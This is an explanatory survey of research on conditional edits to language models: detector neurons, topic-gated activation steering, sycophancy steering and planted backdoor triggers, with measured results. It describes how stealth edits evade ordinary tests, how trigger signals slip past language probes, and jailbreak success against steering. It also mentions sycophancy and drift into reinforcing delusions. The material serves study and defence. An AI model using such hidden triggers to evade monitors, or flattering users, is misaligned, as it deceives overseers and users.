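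In a comparison over 1,000 single edits, stealth edits gave an average perplexity ratio of 1.0007 on Llama 3 and 1.0008 on GPT-J, while ROME gave 1.036 and 1.068. ROME's higher ratios would be expected because its graded gate acts on almost every input. However, the GPT-J comparison used layer 18, whereas ROME by default edits a much earlier layer of that model, so the comparison may understate ROME's performance.

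An edit that acts on only one prompt protects other responses, but it could also be misused because ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

### Jet-pack blocks

To avoid overwriting neurons, an engineer can put the edits in an extra block, which Sutton and colleagues call a jet-pack. It computes

J(x) = x + W₂ ReLU(W₁ (x − μ)/‖x − μ‖ + b)

Here x is the hidden state. Each edit has its own row in W₁, entry in b and column in W₂, and deleting these three removes the edit. The vector b supplies the bias that Llama 3 and Mamba lack. An engineer can compare every pair of rows in W₁ to find edits that would activate one another, then remove them or tighten their thresholds.

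The vector μ is the average hidden state over 500 Wikipedia texts, and subtracting it spreads crowded hidden states apart. Suppose two hidden states are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the average is (10, 0). Their cosine is 0.98 because the first entry, which they share, is much larger than the second. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Subtracting μ therefore leaves fewer close pairs and raises the intrinsic dimension used in the theorem.

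In layer 18 of GPT-J, centring gave an intrinsic dimension of 16.7, compared with 13.9 for the hidden states that GRACE uses. The theorem's formula gives corresponding limits of 0.22% and 0.57% on the false activation rate. But the measured rates were similar, so centring's advantage in this test was mainly theoretical.

Sutton and colleagues put 1,000 or 4,000 edits into a jet-pack at once. False activations were very rare, and so were edits that responded to one another's triggers, except in Mamba's early layers. They then increased the number of edits to 10,000 and tested the jet-pack on 10,877 other CounterFact prompts, counting a prompt as a false activation if any detector responded to it.

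| Model and layer | Edits that worked | False activations, CounterFact | False activations, Wikipedia | Theorem's limit for one detector, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, layer 17 | 99.83% | 0.08% | 0 | 0.18% |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 100% | 0.02% | 0 | 0.27% |
| Mamba, layer 33 | 100% | 0.06% | 0 | 0.48% |

On Llama 3, only about nine of the 10,877 prompts activated any of the 10,000 detectors, a lower rate than the theorem's limit for a single detector. This is possible because the limit must cover the worst case, a trigger in a crowded region, and most triggers are not in such regions.

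The success rates in the table overstate how often the method can correct a prompt. The jet-pack contained only edits for which gradient descent had already found a working output column, so an edit could fail only because of interference from other edits. On Llama 3, about 17 of the 10,000 edits failed this way.

### Paraphrases are left uncorrected

Sutton and colleagues aimed to change the answer to a single prompt, and they did not measure generalisation. An edit for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" will therefore probably not change the answer to "Who is the PM of the UK?" unless the model gives the two questions almost identical hidden states. The edit resembles the lookup table from the first section in this respect. Text placed before the question, such as a chat system's instructions, could also move the hidden state out of the ball. The corrective experiments tested each trigger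 prompt on its own, so they do not show how often this happens.

A larger θ might catch more paraphrases, but it would weaken the guarantee. An appendix to the paper compares the theorem's limit at two values of θ, using prompts from the two editing datasets.

| θ | Threshold cosine | Radius | Cosine that counts as a close pair | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.980 | Close to zero in middle and later layers |
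| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.805 | About 10% or more in most layers of most models |

These are estimates of the limit, not measured false activations. A limit of 10% means that 1% of random pairs of prompts have a cosine of at least 0.805, which is plausible for short factual statements, many of which share a sentence pattern. HoReN's threshold of 0.85 on Llama 3.1 would correspond to θ = 0.15, which is even wider. But HoReN averages hidden states over many tokens, so its cosines are not directly comparable.

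An engineer could instead add a separate row to the jet-pack for each known wording. This would keep every ball small, but unforeseen wordings would still get the old answer. Exact detection suits cases where the same text recurs, for example when a program sends a model a fixed prompt.

### Transformer-Patcher trains its detectors

An earlier method used the same kind of neuron but also aimed to correct rephrasings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add one neuron to the last feed-forward block for each mistake, or one for each wrong token in a generated answer. They train the detector and its output column together, with three objectives:

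- The edit loss rewards the right answer.
- The activation loss is e^(−r), where r is the detector's response to the faulty input before the activation function. It becomes smaller as the response grows.
- The memory loss uses 40,000 hidden states saved from other examples. It takes the 1,000 that activate the neuron most strongly and pushes their responses down, both below a fixed value and below the response to the faulty input.

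Huang and colleagues tested this on a BERT fact-checker and a 139-million-parameter BART model that answered questions from zsRE. Each run corrected mistakes one after another, about 60 for BERT and 140 for BART. In the table, "earlier edits" means all the corrected examples, retested at the end of the run. The last column gives final accuracy on a separate test set as a share of the original accuracy.

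| Task | Training | Edited inputs | Rephrasings | Earlier edits | Test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Full | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact-checking | No memory loss | 99% | 94% | 61% | 84.4% |
| Questions | Full | 100% | 82% | 99% | 99.6% |
| Questions | No memory loss | 99% | 94% | 21% | 15.4% |

Without the memory loss, the detectors responded to more rephrasings but also to many unrelated inputs. With it, a question-answering neuron had an average activation of 6.78 on its own mistake, 0.10 on random test questions and 0.00 on earlier mistakes. The saved hidden states therefore had a large effect on how the gate was set. They are only a sample, so the trained neuron can still activate on kinds of input that the sample lacks. The last column is also only a net figure.

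In a longer run on zsRE, the original model would have made 2,766 mistakes, but only 2,308 edits were needed, because some of the added neurons also corrected answers to later questions. The wider gates also made the model less accurate. By the end, it had kept 94.8% of its test accuracy, compared with 99.6% in the shorter runs. The added neurons made the model 4.5% larger.

The preferred layer also differs between the two methods. Huang and colleagues found that moving the neurons from the third layer of BART's six-layer decoder to the last raised success on rephrasings from 74% to 81%. No later layer can cancel a correction made in the last one. Sutton and colleagues preferred the middle of the network because hidden states are easiest to tell apart there. They say their theory also covers Transformer-Patcher. On normalised hidden states, a trained detector activates on a cap of the sphere,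 but training determines the cap's width. A wide cap makes more pairs count as close, which raises the limit on false activations.

### Later work on detector neurons

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) later attached a single extra neuron to each of three language models and trained only that neuron's weights. The results indicated that one neuron is enough to produce the right answer for typical factual edits, but such a neuron can still respond to the wrong prompts.

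In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), some of the original group extended the detector to image models, using it to mark a model so that its owner can identify a copy. They reversed the order of construction, first drawing the detector's direction at random and then optimising an image to activate it. This works because pixels, unlike words, can change gradually. When they installed such detectors in networks for image classification and object detection, no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the optimised one. This is an easier test to pass than requiring that no ordinary image activate the neuron at all.

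The paper also proves two new limits on false activations. The first averages over randomly drawn detectors, and for a given overall spread of the hidden states it shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. The second applies to a detector that is already in place. An engineer runs m independent samples through the model, counts the number j that activate the detector, and computes

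P(false activation) ≤ 1 − max over ε > 0 of ((m − j)/m − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2mε²))

This limit needs no estimate of intrinsic dimension, so it could also be used to check a text detector after installation. But it is conservative. With 10,000 samples and no activations, it gives about 2%, and it would take roughly 13 million samples without an activation to reach the 0.07% that the selectivity theorem gives for n = 20. The theorem appears to need far less data because 20,000 prompts form about 200 million pairs from which to estimate n. However, the theorem's figure is only as reliable as the estimate of n, while the newer limit already accounts for sampling error.

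## Conditional steering, a behaviour switched on by topic

Most edits described so far change a model's answer to one question. Conditional steering changes a behaviour, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, only when the input matches a chosen topic. It adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights.

### Why plain steering affects every input

Activation steering replaces a hidden state h at one or more layers with

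h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to run two contrasting groups of examples through the model, such as replies that refuse and replies that comply, and subtract one group's average hidden state from the other's.

Neither α nor v depends on the input, so steering adds the same vector for every prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect still depends on the hidden state and on what the later layers do with it. But steering strong enough to make a model refuse harmful requests often makes it refuse harmless ones too. A small Qwen model steered this way, for example, declined to name two countries that use the euro.

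### How CAST decides when to steer

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) makes steering depend on the prompt's topic. Its method, CAST, uses a behaviour vector v to produce the refusal and a condition vector c to detect the topic. CAST has five steps.

1. Extract the behaviour vector. Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusing and complying replies, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the hidden states over each opening, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component, the direction along which the examples vary most.

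2. Extract the condition vector in the same way, but from whole prompts. For harmfulness they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts covering 45 kinds of harm, each paired with a harmless instruction from a dataset called Alpaca.

3. Compute the match strength. CAST projects h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and its projection:

   sim = cos(h, proj_c h), where proj_c h = ((h · c)/(c · c)) c

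This equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. With c = (1, 0), the hidden states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, although they point in opposite directions along c. In practice, CAST also applies tanh to the projection, which compresses large values.

4. Choose the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of comparison. A search over the first half of the layers tries many combinations on the training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, 2T/(2T + F + M). Here T is the number of correct activations, F of false ones and M of missed ones.

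5. Apply the rule. If the similarity is on the chosen side of θ, CAST adds αv at the behaviour layers for every token of the reply. It checks the condition only once, when the model first processes the prompt.

Lee and colleagues explain that the direction of comparison has to be searched for because different layers may represent the same topic in different directions. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model derived from Llama 3, the harmfulness condition is met when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. In the small Qwen model it is met above 0.031 at layer 8, and in Zephyr above 0.558 at layer 2. As with the thresholds for stored facts, these values do not transfer between models.

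Principal component analysis does not use the labels "harmful" and "harmless". It finds the largest difference among the examples, and since the two groups came from different sources, part of that difference could be writing style.

### Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. Each cell gives the refusal rates without steering, with steering on every prompt, and with CAST.

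| Model | Harmful: none / all / CAST | Harmless: none / all / CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8% / 100% / 90.7% | 0% / 96.4% / 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% / 77.1% / 69.8% | 0.6% / 46.0% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% / 93.3% / 86.2% | 5.2% / 89.6% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr | 35.8% / 99.3% / 88.2% | 0.2% / 94.8% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% / 98.0% / 83.3% | 1.0% / 91.8% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7% / 84.4% / 86.7% | 3.0% / 80.6% / 3.2% |
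| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% / 99.1% / 83.3% | 2.4% / 98.6% / 3.0% |

The gate prevented nearly all of the harmless refusals that plain steering caused. The refusal rates reflect errors by both the gate and the behaviour vector, but a rough calculation separates them. On Hermes 2 Pro, steering every prompt raised harmful refusals by 78.7 points and CAST raised them by 64.0, so the gate probably opened on about 81% of harmful prompts. The same calculation gives 76% to 83% for the other models, excluding the larger Qwen, which steering barely affected. For harmless prompts, it suggests the gate opened on between 0.3% and 7%. These estimates assume that the prompts that opened the gate were otherwise typical of their group.

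As with any rare trigger, false activations can outnumber correct ones. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful, CAST on Hermes 2 Pro would add about 64 refusals of harmful prompts and 139 of harmless ones in every 10,000 prompts. The search in step 4 does not account for this imbalance because it uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

### Combining and reversing conditions

An operator can join several conditions with "or". To test this, Lee and colleagues rewrote 1,300 everyday instructions into versions about sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. Each condition vector contrasted one category with all the others, including the original instructions. Differences in style were less of a problem here than in the harmfulness experiment because the rewritten prompts kept a similar sentence structure.

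The resulting rules could add refusal for one category or for several at once. Subtracting the behaviour vector removed refusals that a model already made. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others worked less well, because the two changes could conflict. Joining conditions also adds up their errors, so five conditions that each trigger falsely on 2% of prompts would together trigger falsely on up to 10%.

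Reversing the comparison makes the gate open on exactly the inputs that previously left it closed. A health assistant could use this to refuse everything except health questions. The two kinds of error also swap, so the assistant would refuse every health question that the original gate would have missed. Models with such rules also refused prompts from four categories absent from the training data, including gambling and malware. The rules worked better for distinctive topics. A model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions, because legal questions are closer in meaning to the other topics.

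### False activations on mathematics

The harmless prompts in the main CAST experiment were everyday instructions. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran CAST as a baseline on a wider range of inputs in *AlphaSteer*. They measured how often each model resisted seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts that disguise a harmful request), how often it answered safe questions from XSTest (a test for excessive refusal), and how well it solved mathematics problems. The results for Llama 3.1 were as follows.

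| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest answered | GSM8K mathematics | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% | 45% |
| Steering every prompt | 100% | 4.0% | 65% | 37% |
| CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% | 46% |

CAST also scored zero on both mathematics tests with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Sheng and colleagues conclude that it misclassified the problems as malicious prompts and refused them. Yet it answered most of the safe questions in XSTest, so its worst false activations were on mathematics, a subject far from the trigger.

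CAST can make such errors because its threshold splits all inputs into two groups, and a topic missing from the examples may land in either. Unfamiliar text normally falls outside GRACE's small balls. Under a "below 0.048" rule like the one for Hermes 2 Pro, a prompt with almost no component along the condition vector would activate the edit. However, the gate was not the only difference in the comparison. Steering every prompt with AlphaSteer's own refusal vector left Llama able to solve 65% of the GSM8K problems, so the CAST baseline must have used a more disruptive vector or strength. CAST might also have done much better with a threshold tuned on harmless examples that included mathematics.

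AlphaSteer has no threshold. It adapts the projection from AlphaEdit, learning a matrix that sends the hidden states of benign prompts to almost zero and those of malicious prompts to a refusal vector r. Since r is the same for every malicious prompt, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h + λ(w · h)r

where w is nearly at right angles to the benign examples. The match strength w · h sets the size of the push, as in ROME. As with AlphaEdit, the protection is approximate and covers only directions found in the benign sample.

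### Hard and proportional gates

CAST uses a hard gate, which adds either the whole behaviour vector or nothing. The adaptive version of *Angular Steering* (2025) also uses a hard gate, rotating a hidden state only if its component along the chosen feature is positive. A proportional gate varies the strength of the edit. For example, SADI amplifies selected entries of the hidden state in proportion to their own activation, according to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026).

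Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, criticise binary triggers and decisions made once per prompt as too imprecise. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic classifier at each layer to distinguish unwanted text from a control set that should stay unaffected. At every token, the classifier's probability becomes the strength of the steering:

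h′ = h + g(h)αv, where g(h) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ · h + b))

Here θ and b are the classifier's learned weights. A score θ · h + b of 0 gives half the push, −4 gives about 2% and 4 gives about 98%. The classifier learns from averages over whole texts, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic, but it then scores each token separately.

With a hard gate, slightly rewording an input near the threshold can switch the behaviour fully on or off. A proportional gate applies partial steering to such inputs, which may be too weak to produce a refusal but still disturb the answer. A proportional gate also never closes completely, whereas a closed hard gate leaves the model's computation unchanged.

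In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods at a similar loss of capability. For each method, they chose the strength that best suppressed the unwanted content while keeping perplexity within 5% of the original model's, and the probability of choosing right answers on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, within 3%. The tasks were to avoid toxic continuations and to avoid mentioning a concept, such as football. Scores on the second task are percentages of the unsteered rate.

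| Task and model | No steering | CAST | DSAS | CAST + GAPS | DSAS + GAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 3 | 6.52% | 3.70% | 3.52% | 2.14% | 0.48% |
| Toxicity, Qwen 3 | 6.42% | 3.56% | 4.06% | 2.12% | 2.32% |
| Concept, Gemma 3 | 100% | 65% | 68% | 49% | 53% |
| Concept, Qwen 3 | 100% | 67% | 66% | 61% | 59% |

CAST and DSAS each did better in two of the four rows, so neither type of gate had a clear advantage. Adding GAPS helped more than choosing one over the other. GAPS gives each entry of the hidden state its own gate. The gate opens only if the entry reliably differs between wanted and unwanted text, and if its current value fits the unwanted text better.

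If an entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in clean text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, it passes the second test when its value is above 1. That cut-off assumes toxic and clean text are equally likely. If only 1% of text were toxic, the cut-off would rise to about 3.3, and the gate would miss most toxic values. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave the choice of prior to future work.

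Other methods detect the topic and set the steering strength in separate steps. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first checks whether a prompt is about shutting the model down. If it is, the system tries up to five strengths and uses the smallest one that changes the response enough.

### Steering against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. Its trigger is a belief expressed in the prompt, which can occur in a conversation on any topic. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in three mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain several feed-forward blocks and a router that selects some of them for each token.

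Each multiple-choice question has two versions, one with the user's opinion and one without. The "belief push" is how much the opinion increases the agreeing option's lead over the other option, in logits. If the lead is 0.5 without the opinion and 2.5 with it, the push is 2. A model that agrees just as strongly without the opinion has a push of zero, so this measure does not penalise honest agreement.

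By swapping activations between the two versions, Hassani and colleagues found the parts of each model that carried the effect, mostly in its later layers. The average difference between the versions gave a direction d, with d̂ as the same direction at length 1. They then tested three edits to the output o of those parts:

- Fixed subtraction computes o − c‖d‖d̂, which removes the same amount from every input.
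- Conditional subtraction computes o − c(o · d̂)d̂, which removes an amount proportional to how much of d̂ is present.
- A learned gate subtracts a fixed direction at a strength that it computes from the activation.

For d = (2, 0) and c = 1, both subtractions turn (2, 5) into (0, 5). Fixed subtraction turns (0, 5) into (−2, 5), while conditional subtraction leaves it unchanged. Conditional subtraction still changes a component along d̂ in the same way whether it came from the user's opinion or from something else.

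The table gives results for OLMoE, Qwen and Granite in that order. The last three columns show scores as a percentage of the unedited model's. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Edit | Belief push removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subtraction | 42 / 31 / 38% | 72 / 65 / 75% | 92 / 93 / 99% | 101 / 98 / 93% |
| Conditional subtraction | 77 / 87 / 60% | 100 / 92 / 103% | 86 / 85 / 80% | 102 / 86 / 66% |
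| Learned gate | 90 / 63 / 32% | 115 / 111 / 115% | 82 / 85 / 89% | 98 / 96 / 96% |

Conditional subtraction removed far more sycophancy than fixed subtraction and preserved GSM8K scores much better. But on MMLU, fixed subtraction did less damage than either conditional edit in all three models. The evidence that conditional editing retains capability therefore comes mainly from GSM8K. Hassani and colleagues do not treat scores above 100% as improved reasoning.

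All the edits acted only at the token where the model chooses an option, so the experiment does not test free writing, and the edits could not change perplexity on ordinary text. Telling the models to be objective increased the belief push by 8% to 29%.

### Where a topic begins and ends

A text either contains a token such as "cf" or doesn't, but there is no comparable test for a topic, so in practice the examples used to build the condition vector determine what counts. In Lee and colleagues' data, "Write three aspects of copyright law" counts as a request for a legal opinion, though many lawyers would call it a request for information. Changing such labels would change the condition vector and therefore move the boundary for every other prompt.

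Prompts that mix harmful and harmless text score between the two groups. Suppose harmful tokens have an average component of 0.10 along the condition vector, harmless tokens have 0.02, and the gate opens above 0.06. If the gate averages over the prompt, as CAST does when extracting the vector, a prompt with 80 harmless tokens followed by a 20-token harmful request scores 0.036, and the gate stays closed. The harmful request would have to make up more than half of the prompt to open it. Checking each token separately avoids this dilution but gives the gate more chances to open by mistake.

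Conversations can also move gradually from one topic to another. CAST does not check again while the model writes, so it cannot react if a reply drifts into the forbidden topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined conversations in which a model drifted from its usual assistant persona and began, for example, to reinforce delusions. The drift came from slow escalation by the user in some conversations and from the subject matter alone in others. The remedy was activation capping, which limits how far hidden states can move along the axis between the assistant persona and others. A cap corrects only the excess beyond its limit, so it suits gradual drift better than an on-off switch. Capping reduced harmful behaviour in the case studies, but these replayed the same user messages, so they don't show how users would have responded to the changed replies.

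### Why editing facts may not be enough

Another argument is that editing facts cannot make a model safe. A developer who wants a chatbot never to help anyone find poisonous mushrooms might try to overwrite everything it knows about their names and habitats, but would almost certainly miss some facts. A user could also supply the missing knowledge by pasting in an article about death caps. Even without that knowledge, a manipulative model could do harm by assuring users that foraging is easy and the warnings are exaggerated. On this view, edits need to change behaviours and eventually goals, because deleting knowledge leaves both in place.

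Conditional steering partly answers the first two objections. A topic gate needs no complete list of facts, and models steered with CAST refused many harmful prompts that were not among its examples. A pasted article about death caps should make the topic easier to detect, although none of these experiments tested this. Misleading advice is harder to handle, because a gate that opened on all talk of foraging would also block harmless recipes. THESIS-MoE comes closer to what the argument requires, since it targets the reason an answer changed rather than the answer's subject. But its learned gate removed 90% of the belief push in one model and only 32% in another.

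Steering also leaves the original behaviour intact whenever the gate does not activate it. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, between 19% and 33% of jailbreaks on average still succeeded against models with CAST, even when the gate was loose enough to block every mathematics problem.

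## Trained triggers and inputs that almost match them

In most of the edits described so far, an engineer chose the form of the gate and could work out how it would respond to an input that almost matched the trigger. When a model learns a trigger from training examples, nobody specifies the gate, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the model responds to. It may respond to more than the trigger phrase in its training data.

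The main examples here are two harmless triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. *Gaperon* (2025) introduced a family of English and French language models whose developers had openly added the triggers to the training data so that others could study them. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model that has been writing English continue in French, and the other trigger makes it continue in German.

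### Do the triggers use the model's ordinary language heads?

An attention block has several heads, each of which brings in different information from other positions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the triggers work through the heads that normally carry information about the output language. They studied all three Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

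As controls, they made up ten fake Latin triggers per language. Each had as many tokens as the real trigger, in total and in each word, so length could not explain any difference between real and fake triggers. They placed the triggers after the openings of 1,000 English passages and had another model translate the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

They then used activation patching, the technique behind causal tracing. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first token of the French or German continuation became. To find the ordinary language heads, they left out the triggers and patched from runs with, for example, a French opening into runs with an English one.

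For each case they took the ten heads with the largest effects and measured the overlap between two sets A and B with the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French (five of the ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six shared). Across all the models it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, whereas two random sets would average below 0.01. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so planting the triggers did not create these heads.

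Lasnier and colleagues also removed the shared heads. This raised perplexity on German continuations more than removing random heads did, with or without the trigger. For French, there was no significant difference in the two larger models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which probably gave the models other ways to process French. The shared heads therefore carry information about French, but those models do not need them.

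### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced the embeddings of the trigger's tokens with random noise and then restored one component at a time. Their measure D is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, and

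recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_clean − D_corrupt)

If D is 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, a component that brings it back to 3.1 has a recovery of 62.5%.

They describe three stages:

- In layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0), many attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the hidden state at its last position. No single head recovers more than about 3%.
- In the middle layers, the hidden state carries the signal forward while most components add nothing to it. Attention in layer 17 is an exception, with a recovery of 22% that varied widely between prompts.
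- The feed-forward block in the last layer turns the signal into French, with a recovery of 62%.

Corrupting the hidden state at the last position in any one layer removed the switch almost entirely, so the signal must pass through that position. The corruption could also make the output incoherent.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that distinguish French from English hidden states, at each layer. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer but classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The researchers concluded that the trigger's signal travels in directions orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of language, so a monitor that checks for French would miss it.

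The evidence that the signal is present is stronger than the evidence that it is orthogonal to the direction from English to French. The paper reports that this direction was stable only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, there was no consistent direction to compare the signal with. The probes may also have picked up the language of the text so far, which was English in the triggered prompts. The model could correctly represent that text as English while carrying a separate signal that the next words should be French.

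### How far the two studies disagree

One study concludes that the triggers take over existing language circuits, while the other concludes that the signal takes a separate path. Both studies tested the French trigger in the same 8-billion-parameter model, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

The methods explain most of the difference between the two results. Lasnier and colleagues looked for attention heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French, and found the clearest ones in layers 27 and 30, near the output. Kulumba and colleagues examined the whole hidden state, and their probes missed the trigger's signal most clearly in layers 17 to 26. Both results would follow if the signal travelled separately through the middle of the network and reached the components that process ordinary language near the end. Kulumba and colleagues take this view because they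 found that the last layer processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

The studies still differ on how much the late attention heads matter. Kulumba and colleagues estimate that the last feed-forward block and the attention in layer 17 account for about 84% of the effect, which leaves little for heads in layers 27 and 30. Lasnier and colleagues did not patch individual feed-forward blocks, and removing the shared heads had no significant effect on French in this model. For the French trigger, the evidence therefore supports a shared final stage more strongly than dependence on shared heads.

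*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a third study from the same group, tested more directly for a separate signal. It used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. The study looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary translation requests or other text. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the French trigger had an F1 score of 1.0, meaning no false or missed activations. Adding selected features to prompts without the trigger produced French in up to 95% of cases, and removing them from triggered prompts lowered the rate of switching by up to 79 percentage points. These interventions are better evidence than the probes for a distinct signal in the middle of the network.

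Many features detected a trigger without controlling the switch. Removing features from the outputs of attention or feed-forward blocks rarely stopped the switch, even when those features detected the trigger reliably. For German, one set of layer-15 features reached an F1 score of 0.95, but adding them produced German in only 7% of cases. In a stealth edit, by contrast, the neuron that detects the prompt also makes the correction, so removing that neuron removes the edit.

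### Responses to inputs that resemble the trigger

Kulumba and colleagues also measured how the model responds when the French trigger's words or tokens are in the wrong order. In the results below, A, B and C stand for the trigger's words.

| Trigger as entered | Share of prompts switched to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (exact) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
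| C B A (reversed) | 69.8% |
| All nine tokens scrambled | 12% |

The last row uses a slightly different measure, the share of prompts on which French tokens outweighed English ones. The exact phrase scored 98% on it.

If the model is meant to respond only to the exact phrase, four of the five reorderings cause false activations almost as often as the phrase causes correct ones. The response also does not depend simply on how many words are out of place. C A B moves every word and still works, while the reversed phrase leaves B in place and works much less well. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early heads assemble each word from its tokens, which requires the right order within the word, and that later heads add the words together, which does not depend on their order. They think reversal may put words in positions that the later heads are not tuned to.

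Leaving words out of a trigger can have a larger effect. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested the phrase "tell me seriously", which was learned in later fine-tuning, whereas *Gaperon*'s triggers were learned in pre-training. On film reviews, the full phrase succeeded in 99.23% of cases and "seriously" alone in 20.94%. Keeping more of a longer trigger could raise the success rate, so the response was partly graded. The paper contrasts the low success of partial triggers with image networks, where part of a trigger is often quite effective.

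For edits made directly to the weights, *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.4% activation on the exact symbol and at most 9.4% under five control conditions.

Some trained triggers are less selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that some words other than the original triggers also produced harmful responses in models with backdoors. A test using only the original trigger and clean text would have missed this.

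An input can also resemble a trigger internally without changing the model's behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), one model's trigger required an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. A plain question about the title of a Harry Potter book ranked second out of 512 texts on an internal detection score, although it would not have activated the behaviour. Meaningless strings of numbers ranked first and third, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a text resembles the trigger.

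### Near misses as negative examples

Training examples that contain either the whole trigger or none of it do not determine where the model should place the boundary between them. Suppose the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" and a detector counts how many of the two words are present, n, then activates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is a score that depends on n. If the examples contain both words or neither, a natural choice is s = 4.6(n − 1), which puts the boundary halfway, at n = 1.

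If training also includes near misses such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", with the ordinary answer as the target, the boundary has to move to between one word and two, for instance to n = 1.5. To keep the response to the full trigger at 99%, the slope must double, giving s = 9.2(n − 1.5).

| Trigger words present | Activation without near misses in training | Activation with near misses in training |
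|---|---|---|
| Both | 99% | 99% |
| One | 50% | 1% |
| Neither | 1% | 0.0001% |

Without the near misses, a detector that checked only for "ledger" would also fit the examples perfectly. The near miss "Basalt ledger:" rules this detector out because the phrase contains "ledger" but must not turn the behaviour on.

SERAC's classifier and Transformer-Patcher's memory loss use the same principle, though the memory loss also made the edits miss more rephrasings. An exact-phrase trigger doesn't have to cover paraphrases, so its boundary can be much sharper than that of a correction to a fact.

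A model learns from negative examples only the distinctions they contain. It could learn to keep the behaviour off when the input contains "tally" or "Basalt", and still produce it in response to "Quartz register:". A fair test therefore needs near misses that were absent from training.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained models with near misses of this kind, called decoys. The models answered questions about capital cities, often after the user had suggested a wrong answer. They were trained to agree with the user after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" and to give the correct answer after decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, the triggers worked on nearly every test prompt, and accuracy without a trigger was about 88%. Khilar did not compare these models with versions trained without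 decoys, so the study does not measure how much the decoys made the behaviour more specific to the triggers.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar aimed to help a defender who receives a fine-tuned model and suspects that it has a trigger. The decoys made the search harder, because a method that detected only that some prefix was special might return a decoy. The four-step search never runs the suspect model, but it needs the original base model and a few clean models fine-tuned from that base.

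1. Subtract a clean model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each matrix.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, find the vector x that the token produces at the input to that matrix in the base model, and compute ‖ΔW x‖. A large value means that the suspect's training changed how the layer responds to the token.
3. Repeat the calculation between pairs of clean models. For each token, subtract the average clean value and divide by the standard deviation.
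4. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, and return the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

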